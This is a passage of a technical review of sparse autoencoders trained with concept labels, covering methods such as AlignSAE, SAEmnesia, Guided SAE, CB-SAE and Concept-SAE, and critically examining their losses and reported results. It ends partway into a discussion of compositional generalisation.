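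An SAE of this kind can encode activations it has never seen and can represent things that nobody listed. However, a free latent may also represent a labelled concept, and a labelled latent may respond to unrelated things. Deleting blond hair by zeroing one latent requires that the latent represent only blond hair and that no other latent represent it. Labels make it fairly easy to get a latent that detects a concept, but these two further conditions are harder to meet.

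### The four losses of AlignSAE

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to GPT-2. Its concepts are relations, meaning kinds of fact about a person, such as "birth city" or "university". The SAE has 100,000 free latents and one concept slot for each relation. When GPT-2 processes the question "Where did Thomas Heath Stafford go to college?", the "university" slot should be the only active concept slot.

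The loss has four parts, with these weights in the 2026 revision of the paper:

L = L(SAE) + L(slot) + 0.01 × L(decorrelation) + 0.5 × L(answer)

L(SAE) is the usual reconstruction error plus a small L1 penalty on the free latents. This loss prevents the SAE from becoming a classifier that identifies the relation and discards the rest of the activation.

L(slot) trains the SAE to choose the right slot. A softmax function turns the six slot values s₁ to s₆ into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct relation's probability:

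L(slot) = −log(exp(sᵣ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₆)))

Suppose the first slot is the correct one and has the value 4, while the others are 0. The loss is then 0.09. If the second slot rises to 3, the loss rises to 0.37, even though the first slot is still the highest. This discourages the SAE from spreading one relation over several slots.

L(slot) does not constrain the free latents. A GPT-2 activation has only 768 numbers, so 100,000 free latents could easily reconstruct the relation without the slot. The slot would then detect the relation, but its decoder direction would contribute almost nothing to the activation. L(decorrelation) discourages this by summing the squared covariances between every slot and every free latent. A free latent that rises and falls with the "university" slot increases the loss.

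For L(answer), a small network for each relation is trained to predict the first token of the answer from the slot's value. Yang and colleagues use this loss to prevent the slot from signalling the relation without carrying any evidence about the answer. They don't use the small networks when they later edit activations. The loss may do some harm because it rewards the SAE for storing part of the answer in a latent that should represent only what the question asks for. A slot has a single value, so the network can predict which of 341 universities a person attended only if that value differs from person to person.

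Training starts with reconstruction alone and adds the other losses later. When the team skipped the first stage, the free latents became highly redundant.

### How well the slots work on invented biographies

Yang and colleagues invented 1,000 people with six facts each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these people's biographies and on questions about them, then froze it. For each of GPT-2's 12 layers, they trained an SAE on the activation at the last token of the question. They used two wordings of the question about each fact for training and two others for testing. For example, a training question might say "go to college" where a test question says "alma mater".

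At layer 6, slot accuracy was 1.00, meaning that the correct slot always had the highest value. On the unseen wordings it was 0.912. At layer 0 it was 0.238, compared with 0.167 for guessing. The low figure is unsurprising, since every question ends in a question mark and, at the first layer, that token's representation contains little information about the words before it.

The unseen wordings are fairly close to the training ones. The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new questions, but many were too indirect for GPT-2 itself to answer reliably, such as one asking for "the calendar date that marks Todd Raul Hanson's arrival". The main results leave these questions out. In a larger test on 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of general facts, the right slot came first for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with unseen wordings or people, against about 1% for guessing.

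The mean squared reconstruction error was about 1,100 times higher at layer 6 than at layer 0 (0.074 against 0.000065). Yang and colleagues regard this as a tradeoff for clean slots. Part of the difference may only reflect scale, because they measured the error on raw activations, which tend to be larger in GPT-2's later layers. Comparing SAEs trained with and without labels at the same layer would give a better estimate of how much the labels increase the error.

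The team then tested whether the slots control GPT-2's answers. In each swap, they asked about one relation and activated the slot for another. When they asked where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and activated the "major" slot, GPT-2 answered "Dance", his major in the invented data. A swap counted as a success only if GPT-2 gave the exact fact about that person for the activated slot.

The abstract of the revised paper gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the paper's tables give 84.7%. The lower figure is the one to use, because the error analysis lists 154 failed swaps at the best steering strength, which is a success rate of 84.6% over the 1,000 evaluation examples. The abstract and the tables might report results from different procedures, since the appendix describes two ways to perform a swap. One replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, and the other adds the new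 slot's direction to the original activation.

The paper's fragmentation score, which estimates how many latents share a concept, has a similar problem. The score is the exponential of an entropy, so a concept spread equally over ten latents scores 10. Yang and colleagues report about 1 for AlignSAE and hundreds to thousands for an SAE trained without labels. The first version of the paper defines the score over the whole sparse code, but the revised version defines it over the six slots. A score over six slots cannot exceed 6, so the figure for the unlabelled SAE must cover far more latents. If AlignSAE's score covers only its slots, it leaves out the 100,000 free latents, where any second copy of a concept would be, so the comparison cannot show that AlignSAE has gathered each concept into one latent.

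### SAEmnesia takes its labels from prompts

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, used the same method to remove objects and styles from images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. They needed no annotators because they took the labels from the prompts, which include the names of the object and the style. They used 80 one-sentence prompts for each of 20 objects, added the names of 50 styles, and recorded the activations of one cross-attention block in the U-Net at all 50 denoising steps.

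These labels are easy to obtain but noisy. The generated image may not match the prompt. Also, each position in the U-Net's grid is a separate training example but gets the labels of the whole prompt, so a patch of sky behind a bear is also labeled "bears".

Cassano and colleagues start from SAeUron, an SAE that Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained without labels for the same purpose. Where AlignSAE reserves a new slot for each concept, SAEmnesia looks for an existing latent that already favours the concept. Let mᵢ(c) be the average value of latent i on examples with concept c, and mᵢ(not c) its average on the others. At a given denoising step, the latent's score for the concept is

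score(i, c) = mᵢ(c) / Σⱼ mⱼ(c) − mᵢ(not c) / Σⱼ mⱼ(not c)

Each fraction is the latent's share of the total activity. A latent that accounts for 5% of the activity on flower examples and 1% on the other examples scores 0.04 for "flowers". The rule assigns each concept the latent with the highest score, and it can assign the same latent to two similar concepts.

The assignment loss then strengthens the chosen latent. If v is the latent's value before the top-k step, each concept that is present in an example adds

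L(assignment) = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−v)))

This is 0.69 when v is 0 and 0.05 when v is 3, so training pushes the "flowers" latent up on flower examples. Examples without flowers add nothing to this term, so the assignment loss never penalises the "flowers" latent for being active on a picture of a cat. Only general pressure from reconstruction, top-k selection and an L1 penalty discourages it. The team's best results came with a weight of 3 on the supervised losses, while a weight of 10 made the generator produce completely white images.

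A decorrelation loss averages the correlations between object latents and style latents, to keep "flowers" from becoming correlated with "Cubism". It does not cover correlations between different objects, or between labelled and free latents. The published formula averages signed correlations, so a negative correlation lowers the loss and can cancel a positive one elsewhere. AlignSAE avoids this by squaring each term.

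For "flowers", the highest score of any latent rose from 0.0166 in SAeUron to 0.0404 after the supervised training. The scores are small because the SAE allows only 32 active latents per example. If all 32 had equal values, a latent that was active on every flower example and on nothing else would score 1/32, or about 0.031. SAeUron's best "flowers" latent scored about half that, and the retrained latent scored above it.

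Cassano and colleagues also tried to recognise each of the 20 objects from its top latent alone. For most of the denoising steps, this worked nearly as well as using all the latents. One latent is therefore enough to detect an object, but other latents may still represent it too. Their removal method doesn't rule this out, because it makes the latent negative instead of zeroing it, which could also compensate for copies of the concept elsewhere.

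In the version behind the main results, the same latent was still the most active for both cats and dogs at 10 of the denoising steps, just as in SAeUron. Using labels from the start of training reduced this to 3 steps. Another variant, which applied one softmax across all the latents, reduced it to zero but produced worse pictures.

### Guided SAE and the copies that remain

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, trained their Guided SAE on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model than GPT-2. They labelled 26 concepts: toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. Each concept has one of the SAE's 24,576 latents. A sigmoid function keeps the latents between 0 and 1, and the label y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For a labelled latent with value f, the extra loss is

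L(label) = −(y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f))

The first term pushes f towards 1 when the concept is present, and the second pushes it towards 0 when the concept is absent. The second term therefore penalises the "toxic" latent directly for being active on harmless text, which SAEmnesia's assignment loss does not do.

To measure the effect, Härle and colleagues introduced a score between 0 and 1 for how completely a single latent represents a concept:

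score = a × (l + g) / 2

Here a is the accuracy of the best latent at detecting the concept, and l is twice the drop in accuracy when that latent is unavailable and the next best is used instead. The value of g is lower the more accuracy improves when latents are added. The average score was 0.27 for the SAE trained without labels and 0.52 for the one trained with them. The SAE trained without labels needed an average of 41 latents to match the accuracy of one guided latent.

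The last column below gives the accuracy of the next-best latent, calculated as a − l/2 from the published values of a and l.

| Concept | No labels: best latent | Guided: best latent | Guided: next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Private information (24 kinds) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Even without the labelled latent for a concept, the Guided SAE has another latent that detects that concept about as well as the best one in an ordinary SAE. The labels seem to have added a good detector without removing the concept from the other latents. This makes sense because no part of the Guided SAE's loss discourages the free latents from representing a labelled concept. The labelled latent is useful for monitoring text, but zeroing it would probably leave much of the concept in place.

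To steer Llama, Härle and colleagues add the labelled latent's decoder direction to the model's activation, or subtract it, rather than zeroing anything. Their success score averages a classifier's output for the concept with a language model's rating of the text's grammar and coherence. At reducing toxicity, the Guided SAE scored 0.98, against 0.95 for the ordinary SAE and 0.89 for Llama without steering. A much simpler method, which uses a steering vector taken directly from labelled examples, scored 0.97. The Guided SAE beat this simpler method by more on Shakespearean style (0.72 against 0.66) and private information (0.53 against 0.42).

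The team also compared using labels from the start of training with adding them to an already trained SAE. Adding them later gave higher scores on all three datasets but slightly worse reconstruction. Cassano and colleagues got similar removal results either way. The unlabelled first stage therefore seems necessary only in AlignSAE, though in these two methods it is convenient because it lets researchers reuse an existing SAE.

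### Whether labels reveal structure or impose it

If an SAE trained without labels has a latent for "university", that is at least weak evidence that the network represents universities as a category. A supervised SAE's "university" latent isn't evidence of this, because the loss forces the SAE to have one. The network might represent the concept in several unrelated ways, or combine it with another concept, and the SAE would still have a single latent for it. Yang and colleagues concede that the one-to-one mapping comes from their training. Härle and colleagues likewise write that supervision enforces the "existence, location, and granularity" of a concept.

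Slot accuracy does little to answer this objection. Apart from the ReLU and the other losses, each AlignSAE slot is a linear probe for its relation, and a probe can read information that the network never uses. An accuracy of 1.00 shows that the relation is easy to read from layer 6, and the failure at layer 0 shows that training on labels cannot extract information that is not readily available there. If the researchers had labelled questions by the first letter of the person's surname, a slot might well have learned to detect that letter too.

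The swaps are better evidence. Activating the "major" slot at a fixed strength adds the same vector whoever the question is about, so the vector cannot contain the answer "Dance". GPT-2's later layers have to combine it with the person's name and look up the right fact, which they did in about 85% of cases. In 115 of the 154 failures, GPT-2 still gave an answer of the right type, such as the wrong university for a swap to "university". So in about 96% of all swaps, GPT-2 responded as if the question had been about the new relation, which would not happen if only the SAE's training had made the direction meaningful.

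The successful swaps are better evidence for the direction than for the idea that each concept has one latent. GPT-2 might use one direction for "born" and another for "birth date", and a decoder direction that averaged the two could still produce successful swaps. The Llama experiments call for the same caution, because steering vectors worked almost as well on toxicity without any SAE. To show that the concept has only one latent, researchers would have to remove that latent and find that the network can no longer use the concept.

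The biography task is also unusually favourable. Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about these six relations, so their labels were almost certain to match distinctions the model used. Labels for a general-purpose model may not match the distinctions it uses, as Makelov and colleagues found when they labelled names by position.

When Yang and colleagues used questions that chain two relations, the slots still identified each relation almost perfectly, but fewer than 8% of swaps succeeded. They conclude that binding a concept to a slot does not give full causal control.

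The objection matters more for studying a model than for editing images. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 organises facts should not rely on latents whose concepts were chosen in advance. An imposed latent is good enough for editing a picture if changing it alters only what the user meant to change.

### Building the structure into the network

The objection no longer holds if labels shape the network itself, because the imposed structure is then the network's own. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried this on a very small scale in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. Their network is an autoencoder, but not an SAE. It compresses colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstructs them. The training uses labels from the start.

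The encoder's output is a vector z of length 1. For examples with the label "red", the loss includes the term 1 − z·v, where v = (1, 0, 0, 0) is a direction chosen in advance. The term is zero when z equals v, so it pulls red towards the first dimension. Another term pushes all the vectors apart to stop them from clustering. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a "red" label, and the team deliberately made the labelling unreliable. Even so, red ended up in the intended place in all 60 training runs.

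Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Subtracting the red component while the network ran raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 they expected if red came out as grey. Cyan, lime and purple were unaffected. Zeroing the weights of the first dimension, which removes red permanently, raised the error to 0.33 for red but also to 0.34 for cyan.

Nothing had stopped the network from using the first dimension for other colours. Cyan is the opposite of red, so the network had probably put it at the negative end of the same axis. An SAE with ReLU can't do this because its latents are never negative, but a labelled latent can still take positive values for a second concept.

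To fix this, the team added terms that push every colour away from the first dimension without needing labels. These terms dominate early in training and clear the dimension, then the anchor pulls red back into it. With five dimensions and these terms, zeroing the weights raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact. Eighty-three labels were enough to give red a known position, but keeping other colours out of that position required a separate loss on all the other data.

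These figures come from the most selective of the best models in each set of 60 runs, and colour is a very simple domain. In a later post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the team calls transformers the most pressing next step. A transformer might bypass the reserved dimension through the connections that carry activations past a layer, or by using attention to retrieve the concept from earlier words.

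## Adding a separate labelled module to a sparse autoencoder

AlignSAE, SAEmnesia and the Guided SAE train labelled and free latents together in one SAE, so a loss meant for one concept can change how the SAE represents everything else. Training the labelled part separately limits this. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) leaves a trained SAE as it is and learns which of its latents to use for each concept. Kulkarni and colleagues make a "concept bottleneck" SAE (CB-SAE) by deleting an SAE's least useful latents and adding new ones for concepts it lacks. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the labelled part first, then an unlabelled part to represent what remains.

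None of these methods needs a person to label the training pictures, because CLIP or another vision model supplies the labels.

| Method | Network studied | Labels for training | Frozen | Newly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASL | Denoiser of an image generator | Two phrases per concept, such as "face" and "smiling face" | Denoiser and SAE | One linear map per concept |
| CB-SAE | Image encoder | CLIP's score for each concept on each picture | Image encoder and surviving latents | A concept slot for each missing concept |
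| Concept-SAE | Image classifier | Presence and position of each concept, from two models | Classifier | Concept part, then free part |

### Finding a concept's latents in a frozen SAE

He and colleagues work with diffusion models that generate faces, churches or dogs without a prompt. Their SAE sits at the narrowest point of the U-Net, where the activation is a grid of 8 × 8 positions with 512 numbers at each. The SAE has 65,536 latents, and they train it without labels and then freeze it.

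For each concept, they train a linear map from the latents z to a change in the activation:

Δh = Wz + b

The U-Net adds Δh to its activation and continues processing to produce an edited picture. Training adjusts only W and b, using a loss with two terms. The CLIP term compares the change in CLIP embedding from the original picture to the edited one with the change from "face" to "smiling face". It is lowest when the two changes point in the same direction. The pixel term penalises any difference between the two pictures, so the map should add a smile and change little else. Training uses 1,000 real photographs, which don't need smile labels.

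Each latent has a column of 512 weights in W. He and colleagues treat the latents with the largest weights as belonging to the concept, although their formula doesn't specify how to rank a latent by its 512 weights. To test this choice, they trained a linear classifier for each concept on the values of its top latents. They used 1,000 examples with the concept and 1,000 without it, and kept a fifth for testing. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

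| Concept | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.671 | 0.851 | 0.993 |
| Big nose | 0.675 | 0.736 | 0.818 |
| Young | 0.655 | 0.757 | 0.855 |
| No beard | 0.757 | 0.851 | 0.929 |
| Blond hair | 0.677 | 0.843 | 0.938 |

He and colleagues write that all five classifiers exceed 0.93 with 16 latents, but in their table only the classifiers for smiling and blond hair do. They also give no results for latents chosen at random or by a simpler method, so it is unclear how much the map contributes. A single latent is a weak detector here. The best latents of the ordinary SAE in the Llama experiments were about as accurate, at 0.69 to 0.71, without labels, though on different concepts and a different kind of network.

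The rise from 1 latent to 16 looks like feature splitting. A smile changes the mouth, the cheeks and the eyes, and the SAE may have separate latents for each. Because the SAE is frozen, CASL cannot merge these latents or add a concept the SAE never learned. The ranking will still return some latent as the best one for a missing concept.

CASL's editing method also makes a perfect detector useless for adding a concept. To edit a picture, He and colleagues multiply the chosen latent's current value by a strength setting and pass the result through W. A latent active only on smiling faces would be zero on a serious face, so the edit would add nothing. W can therefore add a smile only through latents that are already active on serious faces, such as one for closed mouths or one for faces in general. The closed-mouth latent would at least indicate a smile by being inactive, but the general one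 wouldn't distinguish smiling faces from serious ones.

The edit direction comes from W, which was trained for this purpose with the CLIP loss, not from the SAE's decoder. He and colleagues present their edits as a causal test of whether the latents match the concepts. A successful edit shows that W contains a useful direction for smiling, but not that the SAE's own decoder direction for that latent would have the same effect.

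### Replacing weak latents with missing concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues start with their SAE that lacked many ImageNet-related concepts and give each of its 65,536 latents two scores. One is the interpretability score, which measures how closely a latent matches the name that CLIP-Dissect gives it. CLIP-Dissect calculates this by comparing the latent's values across many pictures with CLIP's scores for the named concept on the same pictures.

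The steerability score uses LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA receives each picture as activations from an image encoder. Kulkarni and colleagues give it a blank white picture, set one latent to a high value and ask for a one-word description. They measure how close the answer is in meaning to the latent's name. A latent named "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "dishwasher", but one named "file cabinet" made it answer "fax".

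They add the two scores, keep the best 30,000 latents and delete the rest. Next, they go through the user's list of concepts and add a slot for each one that the surviving latents lack. With a list of 4,729 concepts, this gave about 2,200 slots. For an activation x, the CB-SAE computes

c = E₂(x − b)

x̂ = D₁z + D₂ top5(c) + b

where z and D₁ are the values and directions of the surviving latents, and E₂ and D₂ are the new encoder and decoder. The top5 function keeps only the five largest slot values.

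Training alternates between three losses and never changes the surviving latents:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared error between x and x̂. It trains both E₂ and D₂ to make up for the deleted latents.
- The interpretability loss trains only E₂. It compares each slot's values over a batch of pictures with CLIP's scores for that concept, after cubing both. Cubing turns 0.9 into 0.729 and 0.3 into 0.027, so the pictures that match the concept best have the most influence.
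- The steerability loss trains only D₂. It passes the reconstruction x̂ back through E₂ and compares the resulting slot values with CLIP's scores for the original picture.

The steerability loss trains D₂ to produce activations from which E₂ can recover the right concepts. Despite its name, it involves no steering, since no slot is set to a new value during training and LLaVA isn't used. Removing the loss lowered steerability by only about 3%.

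An earlier module from the same group, the concept-bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE), was trained on actual interventions. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) placed it inside frozen image generators. During training, they changed one concept at random, generated the new picture and used a classifier to check that the concept had changed. In their hardest setting, this step and a related loss raised the success rate of interventions from 6.5% to 20.6%. This approach requires running the generator during training. CB-SAE does not, so the same training method works for both LLaVA and the image generator UnCLIP.

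The next table gives the results for two versions of LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 encodes images with CLIP, and LLaVA-MORE encodes them with DINOv2, which was trained without captions. All scores range from 0 to 1. Monosemanticity measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5, SAE | LLaVA-1.5, CB-SAE | LLaVA-MORE, SAE | LLaVA-MORE, CB-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
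| Interpretability (CLIP-Dissect) | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.194 | 0.291 |
| Monosemanticity | 0.517 | 0.556 | 0.553 | 0.598 |
| Steerability, other latents at zero | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.179 | 0.192 |
| Steerability, other latents as for a white picture | 0.203 | 0.250 | 0.177 | 0.189 |

On average, steerability rose by about 27% for LLaVA-1.5 and 7% for LLaVA-MORE. Kulkarni and colleagues report 14% for LLaVA-MORE, which doesn't match the scores in their table. The error also affects the average gain of 14.5% in their abstract, which should be about 12%.

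Much of the improvement comes from deleting latents. Kulkarni and colleagues remove the latents with the lowest interpretability and steerability, then report the average of both measures for what is left, so the averages would rise even without labels. The surviving latents alone score about as well as the whole CB-SAE.

A version with no SAE latents gives a better idea of what the labels contribute. In their appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues report that this version, a module with a slot for every concept on the list, scored 0.308 for interpretability with LLaVA-1.5, well above the full CB-SAE. It scored 0.238 and 0.232 on the two steerability tests, better than the original SAE but worse than the full CB-SAE. Labels therefore improve steering somewhat, but they mainly improve how well the latents match their names.

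The deletions reduced accuracy only slightly. CLIP classified ImageNet pictures correctly 73.8% of the time from the CB-SAE's reconstructed activations, compared with 74.1% from the original SAE's. However, the slots have to help replace more than 35,000 deleted latents, and the latents that scored low on both measures had contributed the most to reconstruction. Training can therefore lower the reconstruction error by putting unrelated information in the slots. For example, if most zebras in the training pictures stand on grass, and the deleted latents represented grass, adding grass to the "zebra" direction would lower the error.

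The surviving latents may also overlap with the slots. Kulkarni and colleagues count a concept as missing if it is not the best name for any latent, but a latent named "horse" could still be active on zebras. No loss separates the slots from the frozen latents, so zeroing the "zebra" slot might leave part of the zebra in place. AlignSAE's decorrelation loss addresses this directly but requires training the free latents too.

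### Labelling where a concept is

Ding and colleagues study classifiers, including ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that they trained to tell men from women in photographs of faces. They argue that a yes-or-no label constrains a latent too little. If the only label is "beard", the latent can respond to anything in the photograph that tends to accompany beards, including the background.

The method they compare against, the concept embedding model, has this weakness. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced it in 2022 because an ordinary concept bottleneck passes on only one number per concept, which may be too little for an accurate prediction. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture

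p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

A user can correct the model by setting p to 1 or 0. But the labels apply only to p, so the vectors can carry other information about the picture.

In Concept-SAE, each concept has a concept token, made up of a score between 0 and 1 and a mask, which is a coarse map of where the concept appears. A vision-language model classifies each concept as present or absent, and ClipSeg, a segmentation model, marks its position. If the concept is classified as absent, the mask is set to all zeros.

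Training has three stages. The first trains an encoder to predict the scores and masks from the classifier's activation. The second freezes the encoder and trains a decoder to rebuild the activation from the masks, each multiplied by its score, so a concept with a score near zero adds very little. The third trains 36 free tokens, with an L1 penalty, to represent the difference between this reconstruction and the real activation.

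Ding and colleagues describe the concept part and the free part as orthogonal, although no term in the loss enforces this. The order of training provides some separation, because the errors of an optimal least-squares fit are uncorrelated with its inputs. A free token that merely copied the "beard" score would therefore do little to reduce the remaining error. But a free token could still represent a beard's colour or texture, which a score and a mask can't express. Setting the "beard" score to zero would not remove that information.

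Ding and colleagues tested whether the concept tokens correspond to the right part of the image by rebuilding the activation from those tokens alone and measuring the error separately for the face and the background. All the concepts were facial, so the error should be lower for the face. Their localisation ratio is the background error divided by the face error, so a value of 1 means the two errors are equal.

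| ResNet-18 layer | Concept-SAE | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.472 | 1.019 |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 1.395 | 1.002 |

The concept embedding model rebuilt the background as well as the face, which supports the criticism that its vectors carry unrelated information. With Concept-SAE, the background error was 40–47% higher than the face error. This test is fairly limited, because Concept-SAE had masks in training and the concept embedding model did not, so some advantage was likely. Comparing the two errors also doesn't show whether the "beard" token contains information about the eyes, since both are part of the face.

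An ordinary SAE would have been a useful third comparison, because it can locate concepts without masks. *ConceptScope* (2025) used SAE activations to mark where concepts appear in a picture and to detect visual attributes with an F1 score of 0.72 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses).

Ding and colleagues also changed the scores to correct the classifiers' mistakes. They set the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 when a classifier labelled a man as a woman, and to 0 when it labelled a woman as a man. They then rebuilt the activation and let the classifier continue. These changes corrected many of the predictions. They worked well at both early and late layers in ResNet-18, but worked better at later layers in a vision transformer.

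The classifiers clearly respond to the directions that the decoder adds. Ding and colleagues also conclude that uncertain concept scores cause the mistakes, which is harder to establish by changing the scores. Adding a beard would push almost any face towards "man", whatever caused the original error. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction might also change a borderline prediction, so a fair comparison would use a reconstruction with unchanged scores.

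In another experiment, they compared the entropy of the scores with the classifier's reliability, without changing the scores. Entropy is highest when a score is near 0.5. At layer 4 of the vision transformer, the average entropy on face photographs was 0.222 for correct predictions, 0.246 for wrong ones, and 0.379 for pictures altered by FGSM, a simple attack that makes small changes to mislead a classifier. On ImageNet the pattern was less consistent, and at the two earliest transformer layers measured, the attack lowered the entropy.

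### Labels from other models

Pseudo-labels are labels that one model produces to train another. They make it easy to cover thousands of concepts, but the labelling model's mistakes become part of the training data. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many examples, whereas if the model regularly mistakes one thing for another, the concept slot will learn the same confusion.

In the CB-AE experiments, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the module on a face generator with labels from three sources. They compared its concept predictions with those of separate classifiers trained on human labels, and measured how often changing a concept in the module produced an image with that concept.

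| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, given only the concept names | 67.3% | 20.6% |
| CLIP, adapted with 128 labelled pictures | 76.1% | 21.5% |
| Classifiers trained on labelled pictures | 86.0% | 40.3% |

Using CLIP's labels lowered accuracy by about 19 points and halved the success rate of interventions. Adding just 128 labelled pictures recovered almost half of the lost accuracy but hardly improved the interventions. The pictures helped more with a second intervention method, which searches for a small change to the activation that produces the desired concept. Its success rate was 29% with CLIP's labels, 39% with the 128 labelled pictures and 62% with full supervision. The supervised classifiers may have a slight advantage in these comparisons, because they probably learned from the same kind of human labels as the classifiers used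 to check the results.

CB-SAE uses CLIP's scores in the same way, but with much longer lists of more obscure concepts. The accuracy of its labels has not been measured, though the face results suggest that it could be quite low for some concepts.

Masks can introduce further errors. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding concepts in the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo, generates pictures from prompts and uses the segmentation model SAM 3 to find the named object. If SAM 3 finds nothing, every patch of the picture is labelled as not containing the concept. This is correct if the prompt named a cat and the generator failed to draw one, but if SAM 3 missed the cat, the cat's patches are labelled "not a cat". A patch also counts as part of the object only if the object covers more than half of it, so a small object such as an earring could be left out of the labels.

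Concept-SAE has a similar problem with missed concepts. If the vision-language model misses a beard, the mask becomes zero even where ClipSeg had found the beard, so both labels wrongly mark it as absent. If the vision-language model wrongly labels a concept as present, ClipSeg may mark a region for it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could impose a misleading interpretation on the classifier, and expect better labelling models to reduce them. They also note that masks suit objects better than abstract qualities or textures; "young", for example, has no obvious outline.

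CASL has no labels for individual pictures, so it avoids these errors, but it inherits CLIP's associations. If CLIP's embedding of "smiling face" is also closer to pictures of women, making a face more feminine would lower the CLIP loss. He and colleagues show this kind of side effect in Asyrp, an earlier editing method with the same type of loss, where strengthening the "smile" direction also changed the person's identity, hairstyle and gender. The pixel term in CASL's loss discourages such changes, but Asyrp's loss had one too.

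Errors of this kind are hard to notice when the model grading the result is similar to the one that supplied the labels. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiments, a small CLIP model supplied the labels, and a larger CLIP model supplied the activations and graded the slots. If both models wrongly associated the same kind of image with "mansion", the "mansion" slot would still get a high score. He and colleagues also use a CLIP-based score as one of their measures of edit quality.

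Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the interpretability test with seven graders, including SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. The CB-SAE beat the ordinary SAE by 51–58% with each, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of grader. The LLaVA-MORE results also support the finding, since the activations there came from DINOv2 and the gain was still 50%. But all seven graders were trained to match pictures with text, so they could share some of CLIP's mistakes.

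Neither test measures how often a slot's assigned name matches the concept the user requested. CLIP-Dissect names each slot after training, and the steerability test compares LLaVA's answer with that name. Suppose a slot intended for "mansion" responds to any large building. CLIP-Dissect could name it "building", and the slot would score well on both tests if it made LLaVA answer "building", even though the user wanted mansions.

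Human graders provide a more independent check. In the CB-AE study, people labelled generated faces for smiling or gender. Their labels agreed with the module's predictions 86% of the time for smiling and 94% for gender, compared with 92% and 100% for the automatic classifiers. People also judged more interventions successful than the classifiers did, at 77% against 66% for smiling and 18% against 17% for changing a face to female. The classifiers were therefore reasonable substitutes for people on these two easily recognised concepts. Most of the concepts on CB-SAE's list are harder to judge, and nobody has made the same comparison for them.

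## Combining concepts that never appeared together in training

A supervised SAE learns its concepts from labelled examples, which cover only a few of the ways those concepts can combine. Six groups of four options, such as hair colours and locations, give 4,096 combinations. Anyone who edits pictures by concept will soon want a combination that the training data lacked. Researchers call the ability to handle these unseen combinations compositional generalisation.

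Suppose every example has one option from each of m groups. A combination c = (c₁, …, cₘ) lists these options, and T is the set of combinations in the training data. A model generalises compositionally if it gives the correct output for combinations outside T whose individual options all occur somewhere in T. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) use this condition for classifiers in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. El Harzli and colleagues define it similarly for their SSAE, which must handle an unseen set of concepts by adding their vectors. The correct output is the embedding that the text encoder would produce for a prompt with those concepts.

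### Three kinds of novelty

A request can be new in three ways:

- **New pair:** training includes blond hair and blue eyes, but never on the same person.
- **New larger combination:** training includes blond hair with blue eyes, blond hair on a boat, and blue eyes on a boat, but never all three together.
- **New concept:** training includes no green hair at all.

The definition excludes new concepts, which the SSAE cannot represent. A new pair of concepts also differs from a new larger combination. Two concepts may have a joint effect that neither has alone, and only examples containing both can show it. Training contains no such examples if the pair is new, but it may contain them if only the larger combination is new.

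### A missing cell

Suppose one coordinate of the prompt embedding has these values:

| | Black eyes | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Brown hair | 3 | 5 |
| Blond hair | 4 | not in training |

Changing black eyes to blue adds 2, and changing brown hair to blond adds 1. An additive model therefore predicts 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for blond hair with blue eyes, which is the same as 5 + 4 − 3. Every additive model that fits the three known cells makes this prediction, however it divides the values between hair and eyes.

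If the true value is 8, the prediction is wrong by 2. This difference is an interaction, an effect that the two concepts have together beyond their separate effects. The three known cells fit an interaction of 0, 2 or −7 equally well, so more prompts of the same three types would not reduce the error.

The values above are for a bar. On a boat, every value is 1 higher, so the true value for blond hair with blue eyes is 9. If training omits the pair in both locations, an additive model predicts 7 for the boat, still an error of 2. If training includes the pair at the bar but not on the boat, the additive model with the smallest squared error predicts 8 for the boat. This halves the error because the fit spreads the interaction seen at the bar over the individual concepts. A model with an extra term for each pair would predict 9.

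A new larger combination is therefore an easier test than a new pair, even for a model that can only add. Success on the boat doesn't show how the model would have done if the pair had been missing from all the training data.

### When additive models extrapolate

The calculation 5 + 4 − 3 is an example of a general rule. We can write each combination as a list of zeros and ones that marks the options it contains. If the true values are additive, an additive model that is exact on the training data is also exact on any new combination whose list is a weighted sum of training lists, with weights that add up to 1.

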